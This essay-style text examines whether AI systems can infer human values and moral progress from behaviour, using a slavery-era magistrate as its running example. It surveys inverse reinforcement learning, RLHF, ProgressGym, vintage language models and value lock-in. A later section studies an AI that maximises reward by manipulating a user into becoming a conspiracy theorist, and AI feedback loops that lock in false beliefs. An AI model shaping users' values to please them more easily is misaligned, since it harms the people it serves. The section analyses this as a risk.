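The AI method most directly concerned with this problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function gives every action a score for how well it serves the person's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what this method could learn about someone when nobody knows how rational they are. (This is the Stuart Armstrong who debated slavery and family loyalty with Wei Dai.) They call a complete account of what the person would do in every situation a policy, and the process that turns a reward function into a policy a planner. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

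p(R) = π

An observer who knows only a person's policy π has to work out both their planner p and their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. More observation can't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

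Three extreme explanations of the magistrate's rulings illustrate the problem:

| Explanation | Score for upholding slavery | Score for opposing it | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher score |
| Exactly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Upholds slavery whatever the scores are |

All three explanations predict the same rulings. But a machine that tried to give the magistrate what he wanted would defend slavery if the first were true, try to end it if the second were true, and have no reason to do either if the third were true.

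Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Any explanation of the magistrate must contain enough information to reproduce his rulings, so it can't be much simpler than the rulings. The three extreme explanations come close to that minimum, because each adds only a short instruction such as "score 1 for whatever he does".

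A believable explanation would have to add much more detail. It might specify how far his income from sugar influences him, how much he trusts planters, and why both matter more in some cases than in others. Real biases have many such details. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the extreme ones. One of their reasons is that nobody has found a simple rule for separating people's aims from their errors. But choosing the simplest explanation would fail even if the conjecture were false, because every explanation has a mirror image that reverses all the scores and how the person responds to them. Reversing a sign takes very little code in any reasonable programming language, so the two are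 about equally complex, and simplicity can't even determine whether the magistrate is for or against slavery.

It might help to know how the magistrate reaches his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. If we could see whether she was calculating from her cards or studying Bob's confident manner, we could tell which explanation was right. The magistrate's private notes might help in the same way, but only if we assume that their words mean what they appear to mean. Writing notes is also behaviour, so the anti-rational explanation can be extended to cover them.

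In practice nobody would take that explanation seriously. People assume that others mostly mean what they say and do roughly what serves their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what *is* the case don't imply what *ought* to be without a further premise.

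But ruling out the strange explanations still leaves the two plausible ones, that the magistrate values slavery or that he values justice and is mistaken. If we assume he is roughly rational, the first explanation seems more likely, because it accounts for all his rulings without supposing that he made a mistake.

### How a shared error becomes a strong value

Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons usually make an assumption of this sort. In the standard model, the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b depends on the difference between the two rewards:

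P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is a logistic function. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as a's advantage grows. Rearranging gives the difference in reward that fits a given level of agreement:

r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose answer a treats the slave trade as respectable and answer b condemns it. If 90% of annotators in 1750 prefer a, the fitted difference is ln 9, or about 2.2 units. If 99% prefer it, the difference rises to about 4.6. The more people share the mistake, the more value the system assigns to it. The formula's error model allows only for random slips, so it treats the 10% who condemned the trade as people who misjudged their own preference.

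The next stage of training can make the chatbot give the majority's answer more often than annotators chose it. Developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the strength of the penalty is β, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of giving a over b by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). Starting from even odds, a reward difference of ln 9 produces odds of 9 to 1 when β is 1 and 81 to 1 when β is one half. At 81 to 1, the chatbot gives the pro-slavery answer about 99% of the time, although one annotator in ten rejected it.

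However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that annotators can favour one kind of answer in most comparisons without biasing the learned reward towards it. For example, suppose they prefer the prejudiced answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons and reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth. The nine contribute ln 1.5 each, about 3.6 in total, and the tenth subtracts ln 99, about 4.6, so the average reward favours the unprejudiced answers. Near-unanimous judgements therefore strongly affect the reward, which is reassuring only if people are rarely unanimous about something false.

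Errors do far less harm when people make them independently, provided each person is right more often than not. If 101 annotators are each right 60% of the time and don't influence one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. His theorem also implies that if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding annotators makes it more likely to be wrong.

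Adding annotators helps less when their answers are even modestly correlated. If the correlation between any two annotators' answers is 0.1, the average of 101 answers is about as variable as the average of nine independent ones. With nine independent annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time. Moral opinions are probably much more correlated than that, since people copy so many of them.

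*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for biases that depend on annotators' state while they work. Neural networks often cope well with random errors in their training data, but standard training doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. A bias that moves support for an answer from 50% to 53% shifts the fitted reward by only about 0.12 units. But if the bias recurs across a class of questions, it gives one kind of answer a consistent advantage, and collecting more data of the same kind won't reliably prevent this.

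### Would better annotators solve the problem?

Some answers don't express a value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also make up preferences on the spot and interpret words such as "helpful" differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

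They propose keeping the answers that look like genuine preferences. Such answers tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings, fit with the person's other attitudes and predict what the person does. These tests are a sensible way to catch careless answers, but the magistrate would pass all of them. The person most likely to fail might be a planter's son who had begun to doubt slavery and answered differently from one week to the next. A filter for consistency could therefore remove the answers of people who were correcting a mistake.

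The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why collecting better data of the same kind can't be enough. He imagines an "easy" version of the problem, in which a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this problem is wide open.

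Developers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but a model that predicted the magistrate perfectly would only reproduce his rulings. To do better than he does, a system needs an error model, which specifies which parts of his behaviour to discard. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Developers also cannot choose between error models by testing their predictions, because two models can predict the same behaviour and differ completely in which parts of it they treat as mistakes.

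Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people know what they want and are fairly good at getting it. He doubts they would work for designing a city or setting good policies.

### Early attempts to model people's errors

Researchers first tried giving the system a list of errors to look for. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated a person who ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A program that allowed only for random slips inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their own program allowed for false beliefs and the pull of nearby temptations, and gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. In a separate test, volunteers also favoured temptation as an explanation when a simulated person set out for the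 café and stopped for a doughnut.

This worked because the researchers already knew that temptation can lead people astray, and could check the results against the volunteers' judgement. Eighteenth-century volunteers might have attributed the magistrate's rulings to a sound respect for property.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data instead. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they couldn't do this without further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and then tried adding one of two other assumptions: that the person is close to rational, or that the researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks. The second would let them learn the person's errors in those tasks and correct for them elsewhere. The results were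 mixed. Learning the errors could work better than relying on a wrong assumption about them, but the researchers lost more accuracy by using a neural network to imitate planning than they gained by learning the errors.

Better networks might remove that practical obstacle, but the magistrate's case would still be a problem. Suppose we know that he wants honest verdicts in disputes between planters, and find that he nevertheless favours his business partners. We could then correct for the same favouritism when he rules on slavery. But that correction assumes he also wants honest verdicts for slaves. If he thinks slaves aren't owed them, it would attribute to him a value he doesn't hold.

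No error model of real people will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They also cite experiments in which a wrong error model led to large mistakes about rewards and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. That is encouraging for well-understood biases such as impatience. But researchers can measure these mistakes only if they already know the true reward, which is what people disagreed about in the case of slavery.

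### What recent work can identify

Another approach assumes that people get better at pursuing their aims. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person whose poor early choices improve with practice. In one version, the average gap between the person's losses and those from always making the best single choice shrinks towards zero. They prove that some methods can infer the person's preferences under such conditions, and that in other cases no method can guarantee success.

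If the magistrate had started freeing people after ten years on the bench, a system built on this assumption would treat his earlier rulings as mistakes. But it would do the same for a magistrate who began with sympathy for slaves and grew hardened to their suffering, and conclude that his sympathy was the mistake. The method doesn't test whether someone has learned or merely changed. (Whether the history of a whole society could supply such a test is a further question.)

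The most direct recent study of whether a bias can be detected is Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*. They model a user who repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and an observer who sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and a biased user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. The user then perceives success at a rate of

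0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55

An unbiased user with an option that really succeeds 55% of the time would make exactly the same pattern of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two cases, and in their simulations the best classifiers did no better than chance. Similarly, a planter who mistook a quarter of the signs of misery for contentment would behave just like an accurate observer on an estate where people were less miserable.

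The observer can do better by intervening, at least when the bias depends on what the user already believes. A user with confirmation bias overlooks more failures the more confident they are in an option. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up and a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two types almost completely within 16 to 27 rounds. The test can fail when the bias is the same whatever the user believes. Biechy and colleagues haven't tried the method on people, and say nobody should fabricate failures to do so.

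Slaveholders who kept calling their slaves content despite the escapes failed a real-life version of this test. But Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants success and might misperceive it. Their test would not catch a magistrate who knows that slaves are miserable and doesn't think it matters, because he hasn't misperceived anything.

### Moral tests with a majority answer

Developers also want to measure whether a finished system makes good moral judgements. In other areas of AI they use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with standard scoring. In 2025 LaCroix and Luccioni argued that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. Some researchers have proposed using the public's choices as a standard for real cars.

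LaCroix and Luccioni object that philosophers didn't design such dilemmas to have correct answers. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but most wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although this would also kill one person to save five. Philosophers use the pair to expose a conflict between moral theories, so marking one answer as correct assumes that somebody has resolved the conflict.

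They also object that benchmarks presuppose moral realism. This seems too broad, because a relativist could consistently build a benchmark to test whether a system knows a particular society's standards. Realists have good reason to distrust majority answers, since they think a whole society can be wrong. Treating the majority as correct by definition fits the crudest kind of relativism much better than realism.

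The practical danger doesn't depend on that dispute. A benchmark written in 1750 might have had 1,000 moral questions, 50 of them about slavery, with majority opinion as the answer key. A system that agreed with the majority about everything except slavery would score 95%, while one that also defended slavery would score 100%, so developers who picked the higher-scoring system would pick the one that made the moral mistake.

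Errors in other benchmarks are easier to find. LaCroix and Luccioni report that, on average, 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", someone can catch the mistake by looking again. But if the same annotators looked again at the questions about slavery, they would mostly confirm their original answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics" and state whose values they mean. This would at least prevent a company from presenting its annotators' opinions as morality. But we could describe the planters' values accurately and still not know whether the planters were mistaken.

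### Which assumptions would help, and are they moral?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken. He adds that developers can't avoid moral questions by leaving everything to the data, since they have to decide whose behaviour to include. For example, deciding whether to leave out clearly unethical people requires a view about who those people are.

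Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no amount of behavioural data can settle whether someone chose an answer from deep conviction, on a whim, to conform or because they misunderstood the question. This is true only if we assume nothing about people. If we assume that convictions last longer than whims, we can learn something by asking again next month. Spizzirri also argues that assuming a person's values fit a single scale of reward is already a normative commitment, because values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure.

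But some normative assumptions concern only what counts as thinking well, not what is moral. One is the assumption that people usually mean what they say, which rules out the anti-rational magistrate and which planters and abolitionists could both accept.

They could both also accept that people judge better when they have their facts right. Developers could act on this by giving annotators accurate information and asking them again. Suppose that 90 out of 100 annotators in 1750 prefer the pro-slavery answer, and 30 of those change their minds after reading how captains treated enslaved people on the voyage. The majority falls to 60, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 2.2 to about 0.4. The 30 had been relying on a false picture of the trade, and a system could record this without any assumption about whether slavery is wrong. The procedure isn't completely neutral, because someone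 has to choose which facts to show, and a planter would have wanted the annotators to read about the price of sugar instead.

The assumption that people judge badly when they profit from the answer is more controversial. Developers could test it in disputes that have nothing to do with slavery, and then give less weight to annotators who owned plantations. But slaves had an interest in the answer too, so developers would still need to show that profiting from slavery had kept those annotators from learning something.

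Developers can't use any of these assumptions to classify a magistrate's rulings as mistakes if he has his facts right, earns nothing from slavery and sincerely believes that some people's suffering doesn't count. They would have to add the assumption that everyone's suffering counts, unless they could show that he would come to believe this himself after enough reflection. That is a moral assumption, and he rejects it. A system that relied on it would condemn slavery, but it wouldn't have learned to do so from his judgements.

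## Can a system learn the direction of moral progress from history?

A record of many generations might reveal moral mistakes that one magistrate's rulings don't. If later generations tended to correct earlier ones, a system that studied the changes could perhaps learn how moral views improve. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this idea. They worried that chatbots could cause value lock-in by repeating today's moral mistakes to millions of users, and they wanted a system to learn from history how people had overcome such mistakes.

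### Nine centuries in eighteen models

Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. They used it to train language models to stand in for people of the past. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they took a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3, a modern language model made by Meta, and trained both further on that century's text, producing 18 models in total.

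They then put multiple-choice moral questions to each model and turned its answers into 19 numbers. Some of these measure which moral rule a model favours when two conflict. Others measure how much weight it gives to considerations such as group loyalty, or how far it leans towards a traditional or modern worldview. They compared pairs of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

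In the tests, a separate AI model goes through the centuries in order. At each step, an algorithm trains it on the answers that the century's own model prefers. There are three tasks:

- In the following task, the AI model has to match each century's values as they change.
- In the prediction task, it has to come close to the values of later centuries as well.
- In the co-evolution task, it also influences people. The model that stands for people learns partly from the next century and partly from the AI model's answers, and the score depends on how close people's values come to those of later centuries.

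A perfect score is 8 on the first task and 45 on each of the others.

### Extending a trend

The simplest method tested trains the AI model on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative extrapolates future preferences from past ones and trains the model on these predictions.

Suppose a question has a pro-slavery answer and an anti-slavery answer, and we write −1 if a model prefers the pro-slavery answer and +1 if it prefers the anti-slavery one. If the eighteenth-century model prefers the pro-slavery answer and the nineteenth- and twentieth-century models prefer the anti-slavery one, the record is −1, +1, +1.

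*ProgressGym* gives two incompatible accounts of how "second-order" extrapolation continues such a series. By its definition, the change from one century to the next stays constant. The last change was zero, so the next two values are +1 and +1. But a theorem in its mathematical appendix fits a quadratic curve through the last three centuries. If we number them x = 0, 1 and 2, the curve is

−x² + 3x − 1

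This gives −1 for the twenty-first century and −5 for the twenty-second, so the method would predict that people will soon defend slavery again, and more strongly than before. It would then train the AI model on five copies of the pro-slavery preference, because the method represents stronger preferences by repeating them, up to five times.

The rest of the paper fits the quadratic account better, because it treats first-order extrapolation as a different method from following. Under the definition, however, first-order extrapolation would repeat the latest century's preferences.

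Straight-line extrapolation can fail too, because it misses turning points. By 1750 the Atlantic slave trade had been growing for most of three centuries, so a system that extended the trend would have predicted more of it. Extrapolation also can't produce a new moral concept. A questionnaire written before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment would contain no question about it, so there would be no trend to extend. Qiu and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest that AI systems might supply new concepts by doing moral philosophy.

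### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues tested these methods with two kinds of training. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly from people's comparisons without first training a separate scoring model. These are the best scores for each method:

| Method | Following (RLHF / DPO) | Prediction (RLHF / DPO) | Co-evolution (RLHF / DPO) |
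|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 4.3 / 7.0 | 23.3 / 31.7 | 38.6 / 36.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.2 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 31.3 | failed / 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.8 / 6.7 | 29.5 / 30.1 | failed / 39.0 |

On the prediction task, extrapolation helped with RLHF and slightly hurt with DPO. Its success with RLHF may have had little to do with prediction. Repeated training sometimes left a model unable to give usable answers, and those rounds scored zero. Second-order extrapolation also beat following on the task that tests following, where knowing the future should not help, and Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its greater stability. The training method mattered more than whether the system followed or extrapolated, since even the worst DPO result on the prediction task was better than the best RLHF result.

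The DPO results are roughly what we would expect if values followed a random walk. If each step is one point up or down, the best forecast for the next century is today's value, and its average squared error is 1. A forecast that repeats the last step doubles that error to 2, because the last step has no connection with the next one. But the gap between following and second-order extrapolation was only 1.6 points out of 45, so we can learn little about history from it.

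Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive, and report that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. On questions about moral foundations such as harm and fairness, models from all nine centuries gave similar answers. The researchers think this may be because basic morality has been fairly stable. It could also be because every model started from the same Llama model.

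### Running history backwards

The prediction score does not check whether a forecast came true. For each century, it takes the AI model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and then it adds these numbers up. Suppose there are only three centuries. A model with the values of the first might have similarities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to the three centuries in turn, which gives it a score of

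1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4

A model with the values of the last of the three centuries would have similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 to them. Each century is scored by the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, which is always 1.0, so the model scores 3.0. A model that held twenty-first-century values from the start and ignored everything people told it would therefore get the maximum score for prediction.

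If we reversed the order of the centuries, the same rule would give the 3.0 to the model with the oldest values. A history in which people gradually came to accept slavery would count as progress, and an algorithm that predicted it would score well. Neither the algorithm nor the score would reveal the problem, because both depend only on the order of the centuries.

Qiu and colleagues say they make no prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress. They don't reward particular values, such as equality, for their own sake, but they do assume that later values are better, because they treat closeness to later centuries as a measure of progress. The score would be just as high if the changes were directed drift, such as the effect of growing wealth.

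Someone could defend this assumption by arguing separately that the past nine centuries brought moral improvement, for example with a good theory of error for slavery. But then the theory would supply the direction, and the system would learn only the speed and shape of the change.

Reversing the centuries could still be a useful test for future methods. Researchers could put all the texts into the same modern English and show a system the centuries in both orders, without dates. In the true order, some people stop believing that slaves are content after learning how many escape. In reverse, people would come to believe this as the evidence against it disappeared. A system that could recognise correction should be able to tell the two orders apart. But it would need to know people's evidence and reasons, which a list of preferences written as +1 and −1 doesn't include.

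### What the medieval models had already read

Even an accurate forecast from one of these models would be weak evidence that a system can learn the direction of moral progress from history. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, so the thirteenth-century model's training probably included material about the abolition of slavery. When asked about God and the king, it answered, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a person from thirteenth-century England.

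The historical text also had modern influences. Qiu and colleagues used another modern language model, Mistral-7B, to clean it up and translate old English into modern English. One of their samples, dated 1269, opens with a modern transcriber's note. Some of the questions are modern too, such as one about how to interpret a new scientific discovery about the origin of the universe. One of its possible answers describes a mechanical universe driven by chance.

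Changes in the mix of texts could also be mistaken for changes in values. *ProgressGym* reports that legal documents make up about two-thirds of its text, and that the mix of sources varies from century to century. If most of the surviving texts from one century were sermons and most from the next were court rulings, religion would seem to decline even if nobody had changed their mind. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, and say that their almost entirely English collection doesn't represent most human cultures.

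### Models that have never read about the future

Researchers have since trained language models from scratch on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call them "vintage" language models. Their model, Talkie, was trained only on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces similar models for Polish and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

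The cut-offs seem to work. *A Language Model from 1913* tested several of these models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-off than to descriptions of earlier ones, while a modern Llama model showed little change across the period. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie treats a second world war as unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

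Developers find it harder to keep modern views out of a model when they teach it to hold a conversation, because they often use a modern chatbot to write or judge the practice answers. TypewriterLM's practice answers came directly from historical documents, which avoided this problem.

Vintage models tend to pick up the moral views in their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its Classical Chinese model reproduces views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that people now find offensive. Vintage models are therefore a better starting point than *ProgressGym*'s models for asking whether a system could reach later moral views by itself.

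Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Time Machine Experiments*. They gave Talkie and a modern model, GPT-5.5, the beginnings of twelve sentences about contested moral questions, such as the death penalty, contraception and women in high political office, to complete with a judgement and a reason. Talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful, "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions.

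So Talkie doesn't arrive at modern views just by being asked. But the figure of ten out of twelve probably exaggerates how different the two models are. Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, and drew four of them from a list of survey questions on which opinion had changed most. They also made GPT-5.5 take a side after it avoided doing so in 94 of 300 trial answers.

Talkie's answers also do not simply reflect what most people thought in 1930. They matched the majority on only five of the eight questions based on old Gallup polls, and those polls date from 1936 or later. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of past texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. Yakura and colleagues point out that the people who wrote and preserved texts were mostly literate and well connected. A model trained on eighteenth-century texts would therefore learn much more from planters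 than from the people they enslaved and, on Anderson's account of moral learning, would lack the most important evidence.

Yakura and colleagues didn't set out to test whether arguments could change Talkie's views, but some people who talked to it noticed that it endorsed equality in general while judging particular groups differently. The slaveholder Brisbane faced a similar conflict between his republican principles and slavery. Researchers could point out such conflicts to a vintage model, give it facts that were missing from its training texts, and record which views it revised. They would also have to argue just as hard for views that people now reject, to check whether the model was correcting errors or would change its views in response to any argument.

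Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind. If Talkie came to accept interracial marriage, that would suggest that someone in 1930 could have done so too. It wouldn't by itself show that the new view was right. It would also be useful to know whether Talkie changed its answer because it was shown a fact, shown an inconsistency or simply told the same thing repeatedly.

Some later moral views may depend on events that no argument could replace. Yakura and colleagues suggest continuing to train two versions of Talkie, up to 1950, one with the history of the Second World War and one without it. If only the first version produced text rejecting racist doctrines, that would support Hopster's suggestion that people learned from seeing the results of those doctrines. But nearly all writing from the period refers to the war, so researchers would have to invent the second history and would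 have no real record to check it against.

### When the system changes the values it learns

A chatbot that learns from its users can also change them, and developers may then train it on values it helped to produce. This feedback loop doesn't arise when an algorithm learns from records of the thirteenth century, because it can't change the past.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a system serves someone whose values may change. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant has to act on either her earlier preferences or her later ones.

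The problem is worse when the system can cause the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a believer. The first time the system shows him one, the action scores −100 by his values at the time. He then becomes a believer, and each later showing scores +100, so the total is positive from the third showing on. A system that maximizes Bob's total score over three or more rounds will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

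Carroll and colleagues compare eight things a system could try to satisfy, and find a problem with each of them:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | It may change the person into someone easier to please |
| The values the person ends up with | It may do this even more freely, because earlier objections don't count |
| The values the person started with | It can lock those values in |
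| The values the person would have had without the system | It can't help the person do better than that |
| The person's values at each moment, but without changing how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only the person's immediate reaction | It can still influence the person, and is less capable |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| Every set of values the person might come to have | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

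Lock-in might persist even if developers remeasured people's values every few years. If a chatbot had kept its users supporting the slave trade, for example, they would give the same answers as before.

*ProgressGym*'s extrapolation method resembles the fourth option in the table. It tries to train a model on the values people would have reached without the model's influence. This would reduce the risk of lock-in if the forecasts were accurate. But it relies on people's values improving when no AI system interferes, and they might drift instead.

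Mathematics alone also cannot determine which influences are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. For example, we could replace Bob with a planter and the conspiracy theories with accounts written by people who had escaped slavery. The planter hates the first account, but it changes his mind, and he is glad to read the rest. His scores could be the same as Bob's, even though Bob has been misled and the planter has learned something.

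### How a false belief can become locked in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines what happens when many people learn from one AI system that also learns from them. In the paper's model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity. People make their own imperfect measurements, and the AI combines their opinions and tells them the result. They treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI, so they count some of their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns their overconfidence and passes it on to everyone.

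Whether this leads to lock-in depends on the number of people, n, how much the AI trusts each person's opinion, a, and how much each person trusts the AI, b. A trust of 1 means treating another's opinion as equal to one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. The group becomes locked in to a false belief if

n × a × b > 1

With 100 people, trust of 0.05 in both directions gives 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth. Trust of 0.2 in both directions gives 4, and the group grows more and more certain of a wrong answer, even though people keep making new measurements that could have corrected it.

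This low threshold may be less alarming than it looks, because it depends heavily on how much the AI trusts each member of a large group. If the AI trusts each of the 100 people at only 0.01, n × a is 1, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people also tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

They also simulated 100 people with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. In every round, the simulated people consulted an authority that they believed was an expert but that had got its views from them. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The group started in two camps and converged on almost the same view within 200 rounds. Real people might not agree so easily, since the simulated people were all copies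 of one model.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in records of real conversations with GPT models. After the release of some new versions, the range of concepts in users' messages suddenly narrowed and stayed narrower, although in other cases it grew. The narrowing is consistent with a feedback loop but is only indirect evidence about moral beliefs. It might also have happened because a new version attracted different users or led the same users to ask for help with different tasks.

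In a newer study of how much a conversation can change people's moral views, Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before and after, participants rated how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. But the Talkie group was hardly more likely to report reconsidering their own values.

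People may therefore revise their picture of history more readily than their own moral views, at least in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes. The study doesn't show what years of daily conversation would do. Many participants also found Talkie's views foreign, whereas a chatbot that has learned from its users will mostly repeat views they already find natural.

If the feedback were strong, it would make moral progress harder to learn from future history. Judgements from many countries might converge because people had independently recognised the same moral mistake, or because they had all consulted the same few chatbots. In the second case, a system that treated the convergence as evidence would make the same error as the people in the lock-in model, who mistook their own opinions for independent support.

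## Can idealised reflection separate improvement from drift?

People can come to agree by copying as well as by learning, so it may be better to judge a change in values by how it happened than by where it led. On this approach, a change counts as a correction if careful thinking and good information would have produced it, and as drift otherwise.

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he argued that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want after much more learning and reflection, and act on that, rather than simply doing what people ask or obeying a moral code its programmers wrote.

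### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this and gave him box A would be following his instructions without helping him. In a deeper sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this deeper want his "volition".

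The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more would correct factual mistakes like Fred's, and thinking faster would let people see better ways of getting what they want.

The condition about the people we wish we were deals with conflicts inside one person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. His real motive is hatred, although he sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he became less hateful, as he hopes to, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The last condition is there because people learn from one another. A prediction of what each person would think after years alone in a padded cell would leave this out.

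The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. These rules were provisional, and Yudkowsky had begun to revise them by the end of the paper.

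One aim of the proposal is to discover present-day practices that people will later see the way they now see slavery. Its candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

Yudkowsky's method would have had some chance of reaching the right answer about slavery in 1780. A Jamaican magistrate who upheld slavery because he thought slaves were content would probably change his mind if he knew more. One who knew the truth and didn't care might still change his mind if he and the slaves had grown up further together. But the result depends on whether the programmers counted the slaves' wishes. Yudkowsky would start with every living human and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, but planters building the same system could have started with only free people and let them decide whether to include slaves.

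He does offer a way to guard against this bias. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that could lead even a deeply mistaken person out of his errors, and they should then follow it themselves. An abolitionist could ask the same question about a planter. "Free your slaves" would fail, but "listen to the people your decision affects" might have some effect, and the abolitionist would have to follow it too.

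### A telephone to Archimedes

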